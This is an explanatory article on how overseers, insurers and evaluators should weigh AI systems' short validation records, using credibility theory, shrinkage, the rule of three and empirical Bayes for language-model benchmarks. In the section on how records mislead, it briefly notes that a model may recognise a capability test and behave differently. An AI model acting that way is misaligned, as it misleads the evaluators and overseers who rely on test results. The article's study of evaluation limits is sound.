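# How much to discount AI recommendations when their validation record is thin

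## What a short track record tells an overseer

Hospitals, insurers, regulators and companies act on recommendations from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, often before anyone has had much chance to check how reliable those systems are. A system's overseer is the person or body that decides whether and how far to act on its output. The overseer's main evidence is the validation record, which is the set of cases where someone compared the system's outputs with what turned out to be true. This record can be thin because it holds few cases, cases whose outcomes were hard to establish, or cases unlike the one at hand. The raw success rate is then a poor guide, and the overseer has to discount it. Statistics has a standard method for working out how large the discount should be.

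Suppose an AI system that screens people for a medical condition has raised an alert about one person. Staff have checked the system on 20 earlier cases, which included people with and without the condition, and it was right in 18. In the population it screens, 5% of people have the condition. This is the base rate, the frequency of the outcome before anyone looks at the AI's output. The chance that this person has the condition is nearer 20% than the 90% that 18 out of 20 might suggest.

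The mistake is to confuse how often the system is right with how likely this person is to have the condition. The overseer learns about the system's accuracy from its validation record and from the records of similar systems. The likelihood that this person has the condition depends on that accuracy and also on how rare the condition is.

### The accuracy of the system

With only twenty cases, luck can affect the score a lot. By the Wilson method, a common way of putting error bars on a proportion, 18 right out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 70% to 97%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend this method or a simple Bayesian one for small AI test sets because the textbook formula is unreliable there, giving an upper limit of 103% for 18 out of 20.

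The overseer usually knows something about comparable systems too. Suppose they are right 75% of the time on average. The overseer can treat this group mean as extra cases. If it is worth 20 cases, it counts as 15 right and 5 wrong. Adding those to the actual record of 18 right out of 20 gives 33 right out of 40, or 82.5%.

The same sum can be written as a weighted average. The system's own record gets a weight Z, the credibility factor, and the group mean gets the remaining 1 − Z:

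Z = 20 / (20 + 20) = 0.5

expected accuracy = 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 75% = 82.5%

Statisticians call this shrinkage, which means moving a noisy estimate towards a more stable one, and moving it further when the noise is larger. With 200 checked cases instead of 20, Z would be 0.91 and the group mean would hardly matter. How much the group mean is worth depends on how alike the comparable systems are, which insurers have long estimated from data. Valuing it at 20 cases is about right if the systems' true accuracies scatter around 75% with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. If the standard deviation were only 2 points, the group mean would be worth more than 400 cases, and a score of 18 out of 20 would look like luck.

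### What the alert implies

To turn the system's accuracy into the chance that this person has the condition, the overseer needs the likelihood ratio, which is the alert rate among people with the condition divided by the alert rate among people without it. If the system is equally accurate on both groups, it alerts on 82.5% of people with the condition and 17.5% of people without it, so the ratio is 82.5 / 17.5, or about 4.7.

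Of 1,000 people, 50 have the condition, and the system flags about 41 of them. It also flags about 166 of the 950 who don't have it. So about 207 people get an alert, and 41 of them, or 20%, have the condition. In odds, an alert multiplies the starting 5 to 95 by 4.7. If the overseer had taken the 90% at face value, the answer would have been 32%.

| Accuracy the overseer assumes | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the condition at a 5% base rate | Chance at a 1% base rate |
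|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (group mean only, Z = 0) | 3.0 | 14% | 3% |
| 82.5% (half and half, Z = 0.5) | 4.7 | 20% | 5% |
| 90% (own record only, Z = 1) | 9.0 | 32% | 8% |

In this example, the base rate matters more than the shrinkage. Using the same system in a population where the condition is five times rarer lowers the probability that an alert is correct by more than any reasonable discount to the 18-out-of-20 result would.

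The system may not be equally accurate for people with and without the condition, as assumed. A random sample of 20 people from this population would include one person with the condition on average, and a system that never raised an alert would be right about the other 19. An overseer should therefore ask for both the hit rate among people with the condition and the false-alarm rate among people without it. The false-alarm rate usually matters more when the condition is rare, because most alerts then come from healthy people.

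### One recommendation and a thousand

The 82.5% is an average over what the system's accuracy might be. If the accuracy is 70%, the alert implies an 11% chance of the condition, and if it is 92%, a 38% chance. For a single decision, it is correct to ignore that spread and act on the 20% implied by the average. Winkler and Smith (2004), in *On Uncertainty in Medical Testing*, proved that for one patient the expected hit rate, false-alarm rate and base rate can go straight into the usual formula, provided that uncertainty about the base rate is independent of uncertainty about the test.

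Their proof also shows why it is wrong, though tempting, to calculate the chance of disease for every possible accuracy and then average the results. The average ignores the alert itself, which is evidence about the system's accuracy because a system prone to false alarms produces more alerts. The question was personal for them, because Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme that had tested some 13,000 newborns. The correct calculation gave a 5% chance that Casey had the disorder, whereas averaging would have given 14%.

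When an overseer delegates many decisions, a thin record widens the plausible range of total errors. Suppose the screening system handles 1,000 cases. The expected number of errors is 175 whether its accuracy is known to be 82.5% or only estimated at that figure. If the accuracy is known, the count will vary only by chance, between roughly 150 and 200. If it is estimated from the 20 checked cases and the group mean, the plausible range is about 70 to 310, because any error in the estimate affects all 1,000 cases and does not average out.

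*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) isolates the effect with a coin example. One forecaster believes that each toss independently has a two-thirds chance of landing heads. Another believes there is a two-thirds chance that the coin always lands heads and a one-third chance that it always lands tails. Both give a two-thirds chance of heads on the next toss, but the first puts the chance of ten tails in a row at 1 in 59,049 and the second puts it at 1 in 3.

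Approving a system for wide use is therefore riskier than acting on a single alert, even if the track record and the expected benefit per case are the same. With wide use, there is a real chance that many cases will go wrong together and cause a large loss. Wide use also gives the overseer a reason to start with a limited number of cases and check the outcomes, since what they learn applies to all the rest.

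### Estimates that are numbers

Many systems output a quantity, such as a cost or a duration, instead of an alert. Here the average for similar cases plays the part of the base rate, and the overseer moves the AI's estimate towards it:

best estimate = base rate + [t² / (t² + s²)] × (AI estimate − base rate)

In this formula, t² is the variance of the true values around the base rate and s² is the variance of the AI's error. The fraction plays the same role as Z. Suppose a system predicts that a bridge repair will take 20 months. Similar repairs take 12 months on average, with a standard deviation of 4 months, and the system's errors have also had a standard deviation of 4 months. The fraction is 16 / 32, or 0.5, so the best estimate is 16 months. If the errors had a standard deviation of 8 months, the fraction would fall to 0.2 and the best estimate to 13.6 months. The formula is exact when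 both the true values and the errors are normally distributed. Van Zwet and Cator (2020) treat this case in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*.

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, recommended the same correction for human experts. An editor who finds a manuscript better than 19 out of 20 others will tend to predict sales in the top 5%, even while admitting that book sales are hard to predict. The prediction should fall between the value that matches the editor's impression and the average for books of that type, and closer to the average the less predictable sales are. They thought neglecting such averages was perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction. They also recognized that someone has to choose which average to use. Books by the same author are the closest comparison, but there may be only three of them, while all hardcover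 novels give a stable average across very different books. An overseer looking for "comparable systems" has to make the same trade-off without a formula to settle it.

With AI systems, an overseer risks discounting twice. Developers often train models in a way that penalises large misses heavily, and such models already tend to pull their predictions towards the average. High estimates need further shrinking only if outcomes in past cases fell short of them on average. A probability that already takes the right base rate into account also needs no further discount.

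### No failures so far

If a record of n cases contains no errors, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n. After 100 clean cases, a failure rate of 3% is still plausible. The rule comes from the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases, which is (1 − p)ⁿ when each case has a chance p of failure. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) offered the rule for series of more than 30 patients, addressing surgeons who reported complication rates of zero. For 20 clean cases, the rule gives 15%, and the exact bound is 14%.

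The bound is an upper limit on the risk and a poor estimate of it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, work through the case of a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's risk, but nobody seriously expected it to be that dangerous. If experience with the old agent counts as much as data from 28 patients, Z is 167 / 195, or 0.86, and the expected risk is 0.02%, with a 95% upper limit of 0.11%. These lower figures depend on the judgement that the two agents are alike.

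Clean records have become important in tests of dangerous AI capabilities, where testers hope the system never succeeds. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, examined what such a record can show when the system can keep trying. Testers split a dangerous task into steps and start an AI agent at each step several times. Suppose there are four steps and the agent fails all ten tries at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 tries at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that claim for only 10 tries.

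The method fails for very rare harms. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 uses would be absent from 99% of 1,000-use tests, so a clean result barely distinguishes a system with that harm from one without it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves the general point that once a harm is rare enough relative to the largest test anyone can run, no clean result is informative evidence of safety.

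### How a record misleads

Everything so far has dealt with the luck involved in having few cases. A record can mislead in four other ways, and the credibility factor does not correct any of them unless the overseer changes its inputs.

The recorded outcomes may contain errors. If the staff who judged the 20 cases were wrong one time in ten, at random, a perfect system would score about 90% and a system with a true accuracy of 82.5% would score about 76%. Random errors like these make a good system look worse. But if the staff saw the AI's output first and tended to agree with it, their errors would make the system look better, because they would count some of its mistakes as successes.

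The cases may depend on one another. Suppose the 20 cases came from four clinics, five from each, and results within a clinic had a correlation of 0.5. The record's effective sample size, the number of independent, relevant cases it is worth, is then about 7. Z falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the expected accuracy to 79%, and the chance that the person has the condition to 16%. This problem can be severe in developers' published safety results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines several near-zero results from AI companies and finds that one of them, from OpenAI, concerns repeated runs on a single task. A thousand such runs may provide strong evidence about that task but very little about any other. Dependence between attempts causes a similar problem when the AI is in use. In an example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, a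 single hidden cause determines whether every attempt in a campaign succeeds. If that cause is present 10% of the time, an agent completes two steps in a row 10% of the time, compared with 1% if the attempts were independent.

The validation cases may also differ from those the system now faces, which is called distribution shift. All the arithmetic above assumes that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known beforehand marks either group as easier or different in kind. Distribution shift breaks that assumption. If only the base rate has changed, the overseer can correct for it by using the new one, as in the last column of the table. If the system's accuracy has changed, more of the old data does not help. For example, 2,000 cases from another country would push Z to 0.99, but the precise answer they gave would be about that country, not the one where the system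 is now used. In capability tests, a model may recognise the test and behave differently, in which case more tests of the same sort only give evidence about its behaviour under test.

Finally, someone may have selected the cases, or selected the system because its record looked good. If an overseer tries ten systems of equal merit on 20 cases each and keeps the best, the winner's score will overstate its accuracy. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in companies' product experiments, where the experiments chosen for launch tend to have inflated results. Shrinkage helps with this bias. van Zwet and Cator prove that as the selected results become more striking, the raw estimates exaggerate more, while the average bias of properly shrunken estimates disappears. But shrinkage cannot correct for a vendor dropping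 the hard cases from the record without disclosing it.

### The cost of discounting too much

An overseer can do harm by discounting an unproven system too heavily or too lightly, though the heaviest discount may feel safest. Suppose missing a person with the condition is five times as bad as following up someone without it. Following up is then worthwhile whenever the chance of the condition exceeds one in six, or about 17%. An overseer who ignores the system's own record and uses the group mean gets 14% and leaves every alert alone. The better estimate is 20%, which is high enough to justify following up. If each needless follow-up counts as one unit of harm, leaving 1,000 alerts alone does about 990 units of harm, and following them up does about 800. But if the 20 cases really came from four clinics, the estimate is 16% and leaving the alerts alone is right.

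A pessimistic input isn't always a cautious one, either. After 13,000 newborns without a false alarm, the rule of three put the upper bound on the screening test's false-alarm rate at 3 in 13,000. The chance that Casey had the disorder was below 2% with that figure, but 5.3% with the expected rate of 1 in 14,000. The "conservative" figure would have made the parents and doctors less worried about a child who might have been sick, though Casey turned out to be healthy. Winkler and colleagues conclude that an analyst should be candid about the inputs and not pad them. On that view, caution belongs in the costs, as in the five-to-one ratio above, where others can see and dispute it.

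Overseers also have personal reasons to discount AI recommendations. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, illustrate this with a clinic that uses AI to help detect cancer. The AI raises the value of the clinic's diagnoses from 0.18 to 0.40 on their scale. But they suppose that a cancer missed because of the AI comes to light 80% of the time, and a cancer found because of it only 1% of the time. Once blame and credit are counted, the value to whoever approved the AI drops to 0.15, below the 0.18 without it, so that person would do better to refuse it. The numbers are invented, but it is plausible that the AI's mistakes would come to light more often than its successes.

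Lehner and Yeo's real-world example is Cruise, the self-driving taxi company owned by General Motors. In September 2023, a study reported that its cars in San Francisco had 94% fewer at-fault accidents than comparable human-driven taxis. About a week later, one of them dragged a pedestrian some 20 feet, California withdrew the company's licence, and General Motors took the taxis off the road everywhere. Lehner and Yeo point out that nothing in the accident contradicted the safety statistics. That is true of the overall rate, which a single accident hardly changes, but the accident was still evidence of a kind of failure that a human driver would have avoided. A regulator could reasonably ask how many other failures of that kind were missing from the record because it was so short.

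## Insurance rating and the credibility formula

The arithmetic for weighing a short record comes from insurance. Workers' compensation insurers, who pay for injuries at work, set a rate for each type of business from the claims of all the employers in it. They then have to decide whether an employer with few accidents is safe or just lucky. Life insurers did not have this problem, because their customers had no past claims to judge by. *The Theory of Experience Rating* (Whitney, 1918) uses the example of a machine shop. Without other information, the shop should pay the average rate for machine shops, but if it is large, its own claims history may be a better guide.

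Whitney saw that the weight a machine shop's own record deserves depends on how much shops differ in risk. If all of them were equally dangerous, any difference in their claims would be luck and every shop should pay the same premium. The more they differ, the more likely an unusual record is to reflect the shop's actual risk. After some simplification, Whitney's analysis gave the shop's own record a weight of n / (n + K), where n is the number of accidents expected at a shop of that size. K depends on how much the shops in a class differ, which was impractical to measure for every class, so Whitney left it to judgement.

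### Full credibility and the square-root rule

American insurers came to rely on a different rule, limited-fluctuation credibility. *Limited fluctuation credibility theory*, a textbook chapter, traces it to a 1914 paper by Mowbray, also on workers' compensation. The insurer first decides how many claims a record must contain before it can be used on its own. A common standard requires the number of claims to fall within 5% of its expected value 90% of the time.

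If claims occur independently, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. In a normal distribution, 90% of results lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. The standard is therefore met when 5% of the expected number N equals 1.645 × √N:

N = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082

A record with 1,082 expected claims or more gets a credibility factor of 1. In practice the insurer usually has to go by the number observed. Below 1,082, the factor is the square root of the fraction of the standard that the record reaches:

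Z = √(n / 1,082)

So 271 claims get half the weight and 10 claims get about a tenth. Dean explains the square root in *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter of an open actuarial textbook. Luck in the record adds Z² times the record's variance to the variance of the estimate, where Z is the weight. A record with a quarter of the claims has four times the variance, but halving Z cuts Z² to a quarter, so luck adds no more variance to the estimate than it would with a full record.

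The 5% margin and the 90% probability are both choices. Raising the probability to 95% raises the standard to 1,537 claims, while keeping it at 90% and allowing a 10% margin lowers the standard to 271. A policyholder with 271 claims could therefore get a Z of 0.5 with the 5% margin or 1 with the 10% margin, and there is no way to tell from data which is right.

A deeper fault is that the rule limits how much the estimate fluctuates without ensuring that it is accurate. The rule ignores how much policyholders differ, the factor Whitney had identified. If all machine shops were equally dangerous, it would still give full weight to a shop's own record once the shop had 1,082 claims, though the class rate would be the better guide. The screening system that was right in 18 of 20 cases made two errors. If we count those errors as claims, its Z is 0.04 however much comparable systems vary.

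### Bühlmann's formula

In *Experience Rating and Credibility* (1967), the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann derived the weight that makes the estimate most accurate. Suppose policyholders' true average claims vary around the group mean with variance t². A policyholder's result for a single year varies around their own true average with variance v, so the average of n years' results has variance v/n.

An estimate that puts weight Z on the policyholder's record and 1 − Z on the group mean can miss for two reasons. The record contains luck, and the policyholder really differs from the group. On average, the squared error is:

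expected squared error = Z² × v/n + (1 − Z)² × t²

Raising Z lets in more luck but loses less of the real difference. The total is smallest where a small change in Z makes no difference to it, which happens when Z × v/n = (1 − Z) × t². Solving for Z gives:

Z = n / (n + k), where k = v / t²

This has the form of Whitney's weight, but k can now be estimated from data, as the average variance within a policyholder's record divided by the variance between policyholders. The group mean gets as much weight as k cases, which was 20 in the screening example. The derivation assumes that a policyholder's years are independent and alike, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions within or between policyholders. Z approaches 1 as the record grows but never reaches it, so there is no threshold to choose.

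For success rates, the formula can match Bayesian updating exactly. Suppose the accuracies of comparable systems follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for proportions, with parameters 15 and 5. Bayes' rule adds the screening system's 18 right and 2 wrong answers to those parameters, making them 33 and 7. The estimated accuracy is therefore 33/40, the same 82.5% as before. Bühlmann's formula gives the same answer because k for this distribution is 15 + 5. With other distributions, it gives the best weighted-average approximation to the Bayesian answer.

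Bühlmann and Straub extended the formula in 1970 to records of unequal size, and the actuarial firm Milliman (2011) called their model the most widely used credibility model in insurance practice. The model counts units of exposure instead of years. In one of Dean's exercises, a company insures 9, 12 and 15 vehicles in successive years and has a total of 13 claims. The average across companies is 0.5 claims per vehicle, and k is 10. With 36 vehicle-years, Z is 36/46, or 0.78. If the company insures 18 vehicles the next year, the forecast is 7.0 claims, compared with 6.5 from its own record alone and 9 from the group mean.

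The same extension lets an overseer pool an AI system checked on 20 cases with one checked on 2,000, but the larger record shouldn't dominate the group mean. Dean shows that weighting each member by its Z keeps the estimates in balance with the overall average. If k is 20, the system with 2,000 cases counts about twice as much as the one with 20, whereas weighting by number of cases would make it count a hundred times as much.

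### Estimating k from five AI tools

Bühlmann noted in 1967 that nobody had yet tackled how to estimate the two variances from data. The method Dean gives is now standard. It is a form of empirical Bayes, which means that it estimates the group mean and the spread around it from the group's own data. It works equally well for employers, hospitals or the tasks in an AI test.

Suppose an overseer has tested five screening tools on 20 cases each, and they were right in 18, 16, 15, 14 and 12. The group mean is 75%. For a tool that is right in a proportion p of cases, the variance of a single result is p × (1 − p), multiplied by 20/19 to correct for the small sample. The average of this variance over the five tools is the within-tool variance, about 0.187.

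The five scores have a variance of 0.0125, but some of that is luck. Tools of identical accuracy would still produce scores with a variance of about 0.187 / 20, or 0.0093. Subtracting this leaves about 0.0032 for real differences between tools, a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points. Before rounding:

k = 0.1868 / 0.00316 ≈ 59

Z = 20 / (20 + 59) ≈ 0.25

The best tool's 90% therefore falls to about 79%, and the worst tool's 60% rises to about 71%. If these variances are right, a tool's raw score is typically off by 10 points, the group mean by 6 and the combination of the two by 5, so most of the improvement comes from knowing the group.

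The trouble is that five tools say very little about how much tools differ. Five equally accurate tools would produce a spread at least this wide about a quarter of the time. A rough 95% confidence interval for Z runs from 0 to 0.91. One more right or wrong answer from the worst tool would change the result completely:

| Worst tool's score | k | Z | Best tool's estimated accuracy | Chance of the condition after its alert (5% base rate) |
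|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 out of 20 | 26 | 0.44 | 81% | 18% |
| 12 out of 20 | 59 | 0.25 | 79% | 16% |
| 13 out of 20 | about 4,700 | 0.00 | 76% | 14% |

If a missed case is five times as bad as a needless follow-up, as assumed earlier, following up is worthwhile when the probability of a real case is above about 17%. Whether to act on an alert from the best tool would then depend on a single case handled by the worst tool.

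The estimate of between-tool variance can even be negative, though a true variance cannot. Dean gives an example with two policyholders, one with 3, 0 and 0 claims in three years and the other with 3, 0 and 3. The estimated variance between them is −0.5. The usual remedy is to set Z to zero, but that treats a failure to detect differences as proof that there are none. Testing more tools improves the estimate slowly. With fifty tools and 20 cases each, the estimate of 0.0032 would still have a standard error of about 0.0025. An overseer with only five tools should try several plausible values of k and see whether the decision changes.

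### Baseball averages and the exceptional player

James and Stein proved in 1961 that shrinkage can reduce total error even when the group mean is badly chosen. Their result applies to three or more quantities, each measured once with normal errors of equal variance. Pulling all the measurements towards any fixed guess, by an amount that depends on how far they are from it, lowers the expected sum of squared errors whatever the true values are. A bad guess does little damage because the method hardly moves the measurements when they are far from the guess.

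For m measurements pulled towards their own average, where m is at least four, the weight is:

Z = 1 − (m − 3) / S

Here S is the sum of squared distances from the average, divided by the variance of the noise. The five tools have an S of about 5.35, so Z is 0.63 and the best tool's accuracy is estimated at 84%. The actuarial estimate of Z, 0.25, amounts to using m − 1 in place of m − 3. With hundreds of tools the two formulas would agree, but with five their accuracy estimates for the best tool differ by 5 percentage points.

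In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) tested the method on baseball. They used the batting averages of 18 players after 45 at-bats in the 1970 season to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. A batting average is the share of at-bats that end in a hit. The 18 players averaged .265, and the formula gave a Z of 0.21.

Shrinkage cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01, on a scale where the variance due to luck in each player's early result is 1. It brought the prediction closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players. The early averages ranged from .156 to .400, while those for the rest of the season ranged only from .200 to .346. Players with the highest early averages tended to be both good and lucky, and their luck didn't continue for the rest of the season.

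| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken estimate | Estimate with a limit on shrinkage | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .351 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .329 | .298 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .218 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .194 | .200 |

Roberto Clemente was one of the three players for whom shrinkage gave a worse estimate. Efron and Morris had deliberately included him because he was already known to be an exceptional hitter. The James-Stein guarantee applies only to the total expected squared error across the group. For one unusual member of a group this size, shrinkage can make the expected squared error 4.6 times as large.

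Efron and Morris's remedy was to limit how far any estimate could move. The version of this limit in the table cuts that worst case from 4.6 to about 1.5 and keeps 80% of the expected savings. It works very well for Clemente but makes the estimate worse for Thurman Munson, whose poor start was bad luck. Nothing in 45 at-bats distinguishes a player like Clemente from one like Munson. Efron and Morris could single out Clemente only because they knew about his other seasons.

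For AI systems, the exceptions that matter most may be the bad ones, because overrating a bad tool could injure patients, while underrating a good one wastes some of its value. With a group mean of 75% and a k of 59, a tool with a true accuracy of 50% would get an average estimate of 69% after 20 cases, and one with a true accuracy of 95% would get 80%. An overseer choosing among many tools can reasonably aim for the lowest total error, but someone approving a single tool for dangerous work should treat a very poor raw score as a reason for more testing, even if the shrunken estimate looks acceptable.

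### Choosing the comparison group

All these calculations take the group as given. In a second paper also called *Experience Rating and Credibility* (1969), Bühlmann pointed out that rating an individual policyholder makes sense only in relation to their portfolio. The members of a portfolio need not be alike. It could be all drivers of cars in the same horsepower class, or all the group life policies that one company has written. But a policyholder belongs to many such groups, so someone has to choose which one to use.

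Z is also lower when the insurer defines the group more narrowly. A study of Canadian car insurance by Bailey and Simon found this for drivers' own records, according to The Infinite Actuary, which prepares students for actuarial exams. A narrow class already accounts for much of what distinguishes one driver from another. Less real variation remains within it, so k is larger and the driver's own record gets less weight.

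Suppose the overseer could compare the tool that scored 18 out of 20 with any of four groups:

| Comparison group | Group mean | Standard deviation of true accuracy | k | Z | Estimated accuracy | Chance of the condition after an alert (5% base rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five tools tested | 75% | 5.6 points | 59 | 0.25 | 79% | 16% |
| All diagnostic AI tools | 65% | 15 points | 9 | 0.69 | 82% | 20% |
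| The vendor's earlier tools | 85% | 3 points | 141 | 0.12 | 86% | 24% |
| Tools used in similar rural clinics | 60% | 5 points | 95 | 0.17 | 65% | 9% |

The tool's record is the same in every row, but the chance that an alert is correct ranges from 9% to 24%. A lower group mean can give a higher estimate. Diagnostic tools as a whole are less accurate than the five tested, but comparing the tool with them raises its estimate because their accuracy varies so much that the tool's own record gets more weight.

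Kahneman and Tversky faced the same problem in choosing between an author's three earlier books and all hardcover novels. The credibility formula makes the trade-off between relevance and stability explicit but doesn't settle it. A vendor will prefer the group that makes its product look best, so the overseer should choose a group before seeing the score and explain the choice. If two defensible groups lead to different decisions, collecting more cases from where the tool will be used is more useful than arguing further about which group is right.

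### Pricing AI risks with few claims

Insurers now face the same problem with AI itself. Few people have claimed on liability policies for harm done by AI systems, so insurers have little claims experience for any single system or group of systems. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* (2026), an overview by the consultant Joerg Proeve, describes most insurers as narrowing their policies or excluding AI. A few sell dedicated AI cover, basing it on very different kinds of evidence.

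The insurance cover with the firmest statistical basis pays for a model's inaccuracy instead of harm to others. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold it since 2018. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Munich Re bases the premium on the model's quality and the stability of its performance, and estimates the chance of underperformance from past performance data. It can do this without a history of claims because every prediction with a known outcome counts as a case, and a system that has never led to a claim may have thousands of such predictions.

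Those cases may still provide less evidence than their number suggests. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023) explains that the company's underwriters look at stress tests and at how performance varies over time and across subsets of the data. Large swings between months or subsets would mean a smaller effective sample size. *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* (The Royal Gazette, 2026) reports that Munich Re and the insurer Mosaic now offer up to €15 million of cover that pays out when a system misses an agreed accuracy target.

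Liability cover is harder to price because insurers can't tell from an error rate how many errors will lead to claims or how much each will cost. Proeve had seen no public demonstration of a method for turning test results into a price. Among the specialists, Armilla draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems, AIUC runs thousands of simulated attacks before it certifies a system, and Testudo uses data on AI lawsuits. Many technology companies instead buy ordinary professional cover with an AI clause added. The insurer sets that price from the company's revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, and gives no weight to how the AI system behaves.

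Insurers limit their potential losses when they can't estimate the risk. The Geneva Association, the industry's research body, describes policies with lower payout limits for AI losses and others that pay a preset sum after a defined failure. Since January 2026, a standard American form has let insurers exclude injury and damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies, according to *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* in Insurance Business.

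Insurers can also respond by charging more. Ed Pocock of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned in Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* that insurers without independent access to models may add a margin for uncertainty, which would raise costs for everyone. If the margin is the same for every system, a developer can't get a lower price by proving that its system is safe. The safest customers then have the most reason to go without insurance, and if they do, the remaining customers are riskier on average than the insurer assumed when it set its price.

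More claims data will help only in part. Whitney's formula assumed that accidents were independent, and the rating plan built on it left out the part of catastrophic losses above a certain size. One AI model may serve thousands of policyholders, and a single fault could produce claims from many of them at once. For that kind of failure, a thousand claim-free policies on the same model may provide little more evidence than one. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) proposes collecting the missing data on how often AI losses occur and how large they are. It also recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop, like the one for nuclear accidents, for catastrophic losses that hit many policyholders at once.

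## Testing language models with few labelled examples

Insurers have many short records because most employers have few accidents. Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have them too, because checking answers is expensive. A test with thousands of questions may include only ten about a rare disease or the law of one country. When there is no answer key, as with advice or summaries, someone also has to read and grade each answer.

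When testers have few checked answers, they estimate a model's accuracy on a narrow topic partly from its results on other topics. They also have an AI system grade thousands of answers and use a few human grades to correct for errors in its grading.

### Accuracy on narrow topics

*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) compares three estimates of a model's accuracy on a topic. The direct estimate is the share of the topic's questions that the model answered correctly. It is right on average, but with ten questions its standard error is about 14 percentage points.

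The regression estimate comes from a statistical model fitted to the scores on all topics. It predicts accuracy from the wording of the topic, the language model's confidence in its answers and which language model gave them. Luck affects this estimate less because it draws on many more questions, but the estimate will be wrong for topics where the language model is unusually good or bad.

The empirical Bayes estimate combines the two:

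estimate = Z × direct estimate + (1 − Z) × regression estimate, where Z = A / (A + s²)

Here s² is the variance that luck adds to the topic's score, and A is the variance of the true accuracies around the regression's predictions. Z is Bühlmann's credibility factor, except that each topic has its own prediction instead of a single group mean. Suppose a model gets 5 out of 10 questions right on a topic where the regression predicts 70%, and true accuracies scatter around the predictions with a standard deviation of 10 points. Then A is 0.01, s² is about 0.02 and Z is 0.33, so the estimate is 63%. If the model had got 50 out of 100 right, Z would be 0.83 and the estimate 53%.

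Fogliato and colleagues find A by taking the average squared gap between scores and predictions and subtracting the part due to luck, as with the five screening tools. They fit the regression on one half of the data and measure the gaps on the other half. A regression fits its own data too closely, so gaps measured there would make A, and therefore Z, too small. For a topic with ten right out of ten, the usual formula for s², p × (1 − p) / n, gives zero, so the perfect score would get full weight. Averaging the variance over topics avoids this.

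The study covered four small models, including Google's Gemma-2b, and 12 multiple-choice datasets, some with 40 subgroups of questions and some with more than 200. It compared estimates from 1,000 small samples of each dataset with the accuracy on the full dataset. On average, the empirical Bayes estimates had a mean squared error 30% lower than the direct estimates and 20% lower than the regression. The empirical Bayes confidence intervals were 20% narrower than the direct ones, though some contained the true value less often than the intended 95% of the time.

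The method gains little where the records are already long. On one set of text-writing tasks from the BIG-bench collection, most of which have many questions, the error was 1.0 thousandths for the direct estimate, 1.6 for empirical Bayes and 19.5 for regression. The regression also relied less on information about topics than its design suggests. Removing the information about which language model was answering, or how confident it was, worsened its estimates most, while removing the wording of the topics hardly mattered. In effect, the regression pulled the estimate for each topic towards the same model's usual accuracy.

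That target works poorly for an exceptional topic, as it did for Roberto Clemente. In the example above, a topic with a true accuracy of 30% would get an average estimate of 57% after ten questions.

### Tests with several layers

Many tests group questions into subjects and subjects into broader domains, and a tester may run the same question several times. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a method and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, estimates all these layers together. It uses partial pooling, so the estimate for each subject draws partly on results from its domain, and the estimate for each domain draws partly on the model's overall level. It is meant for evaluations with fewer than about 20 data points each, which are becoming common because a single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

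One of their examples shows how much an overall score depends on the mix of questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, got 47% of 1,257 coding questions right and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Counting every question equally gives about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. HiBayES puts the overall level halfway between the two domains, at about 65%. Neither number is a good guide for an overseer whose staff will use the model only for coding. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly reports a benchmark in which some models led overall but none was consistently best across the individual scenarios.

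Luettgau and colleagues ran each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a test for AI agents, about ten times per model and setting. They found that on a given task, models usually succeeded every time or failed every time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 1,565 attempts, but if attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size is only about 200. HiBayES accounts for this correlation by giving each task its own success rate.

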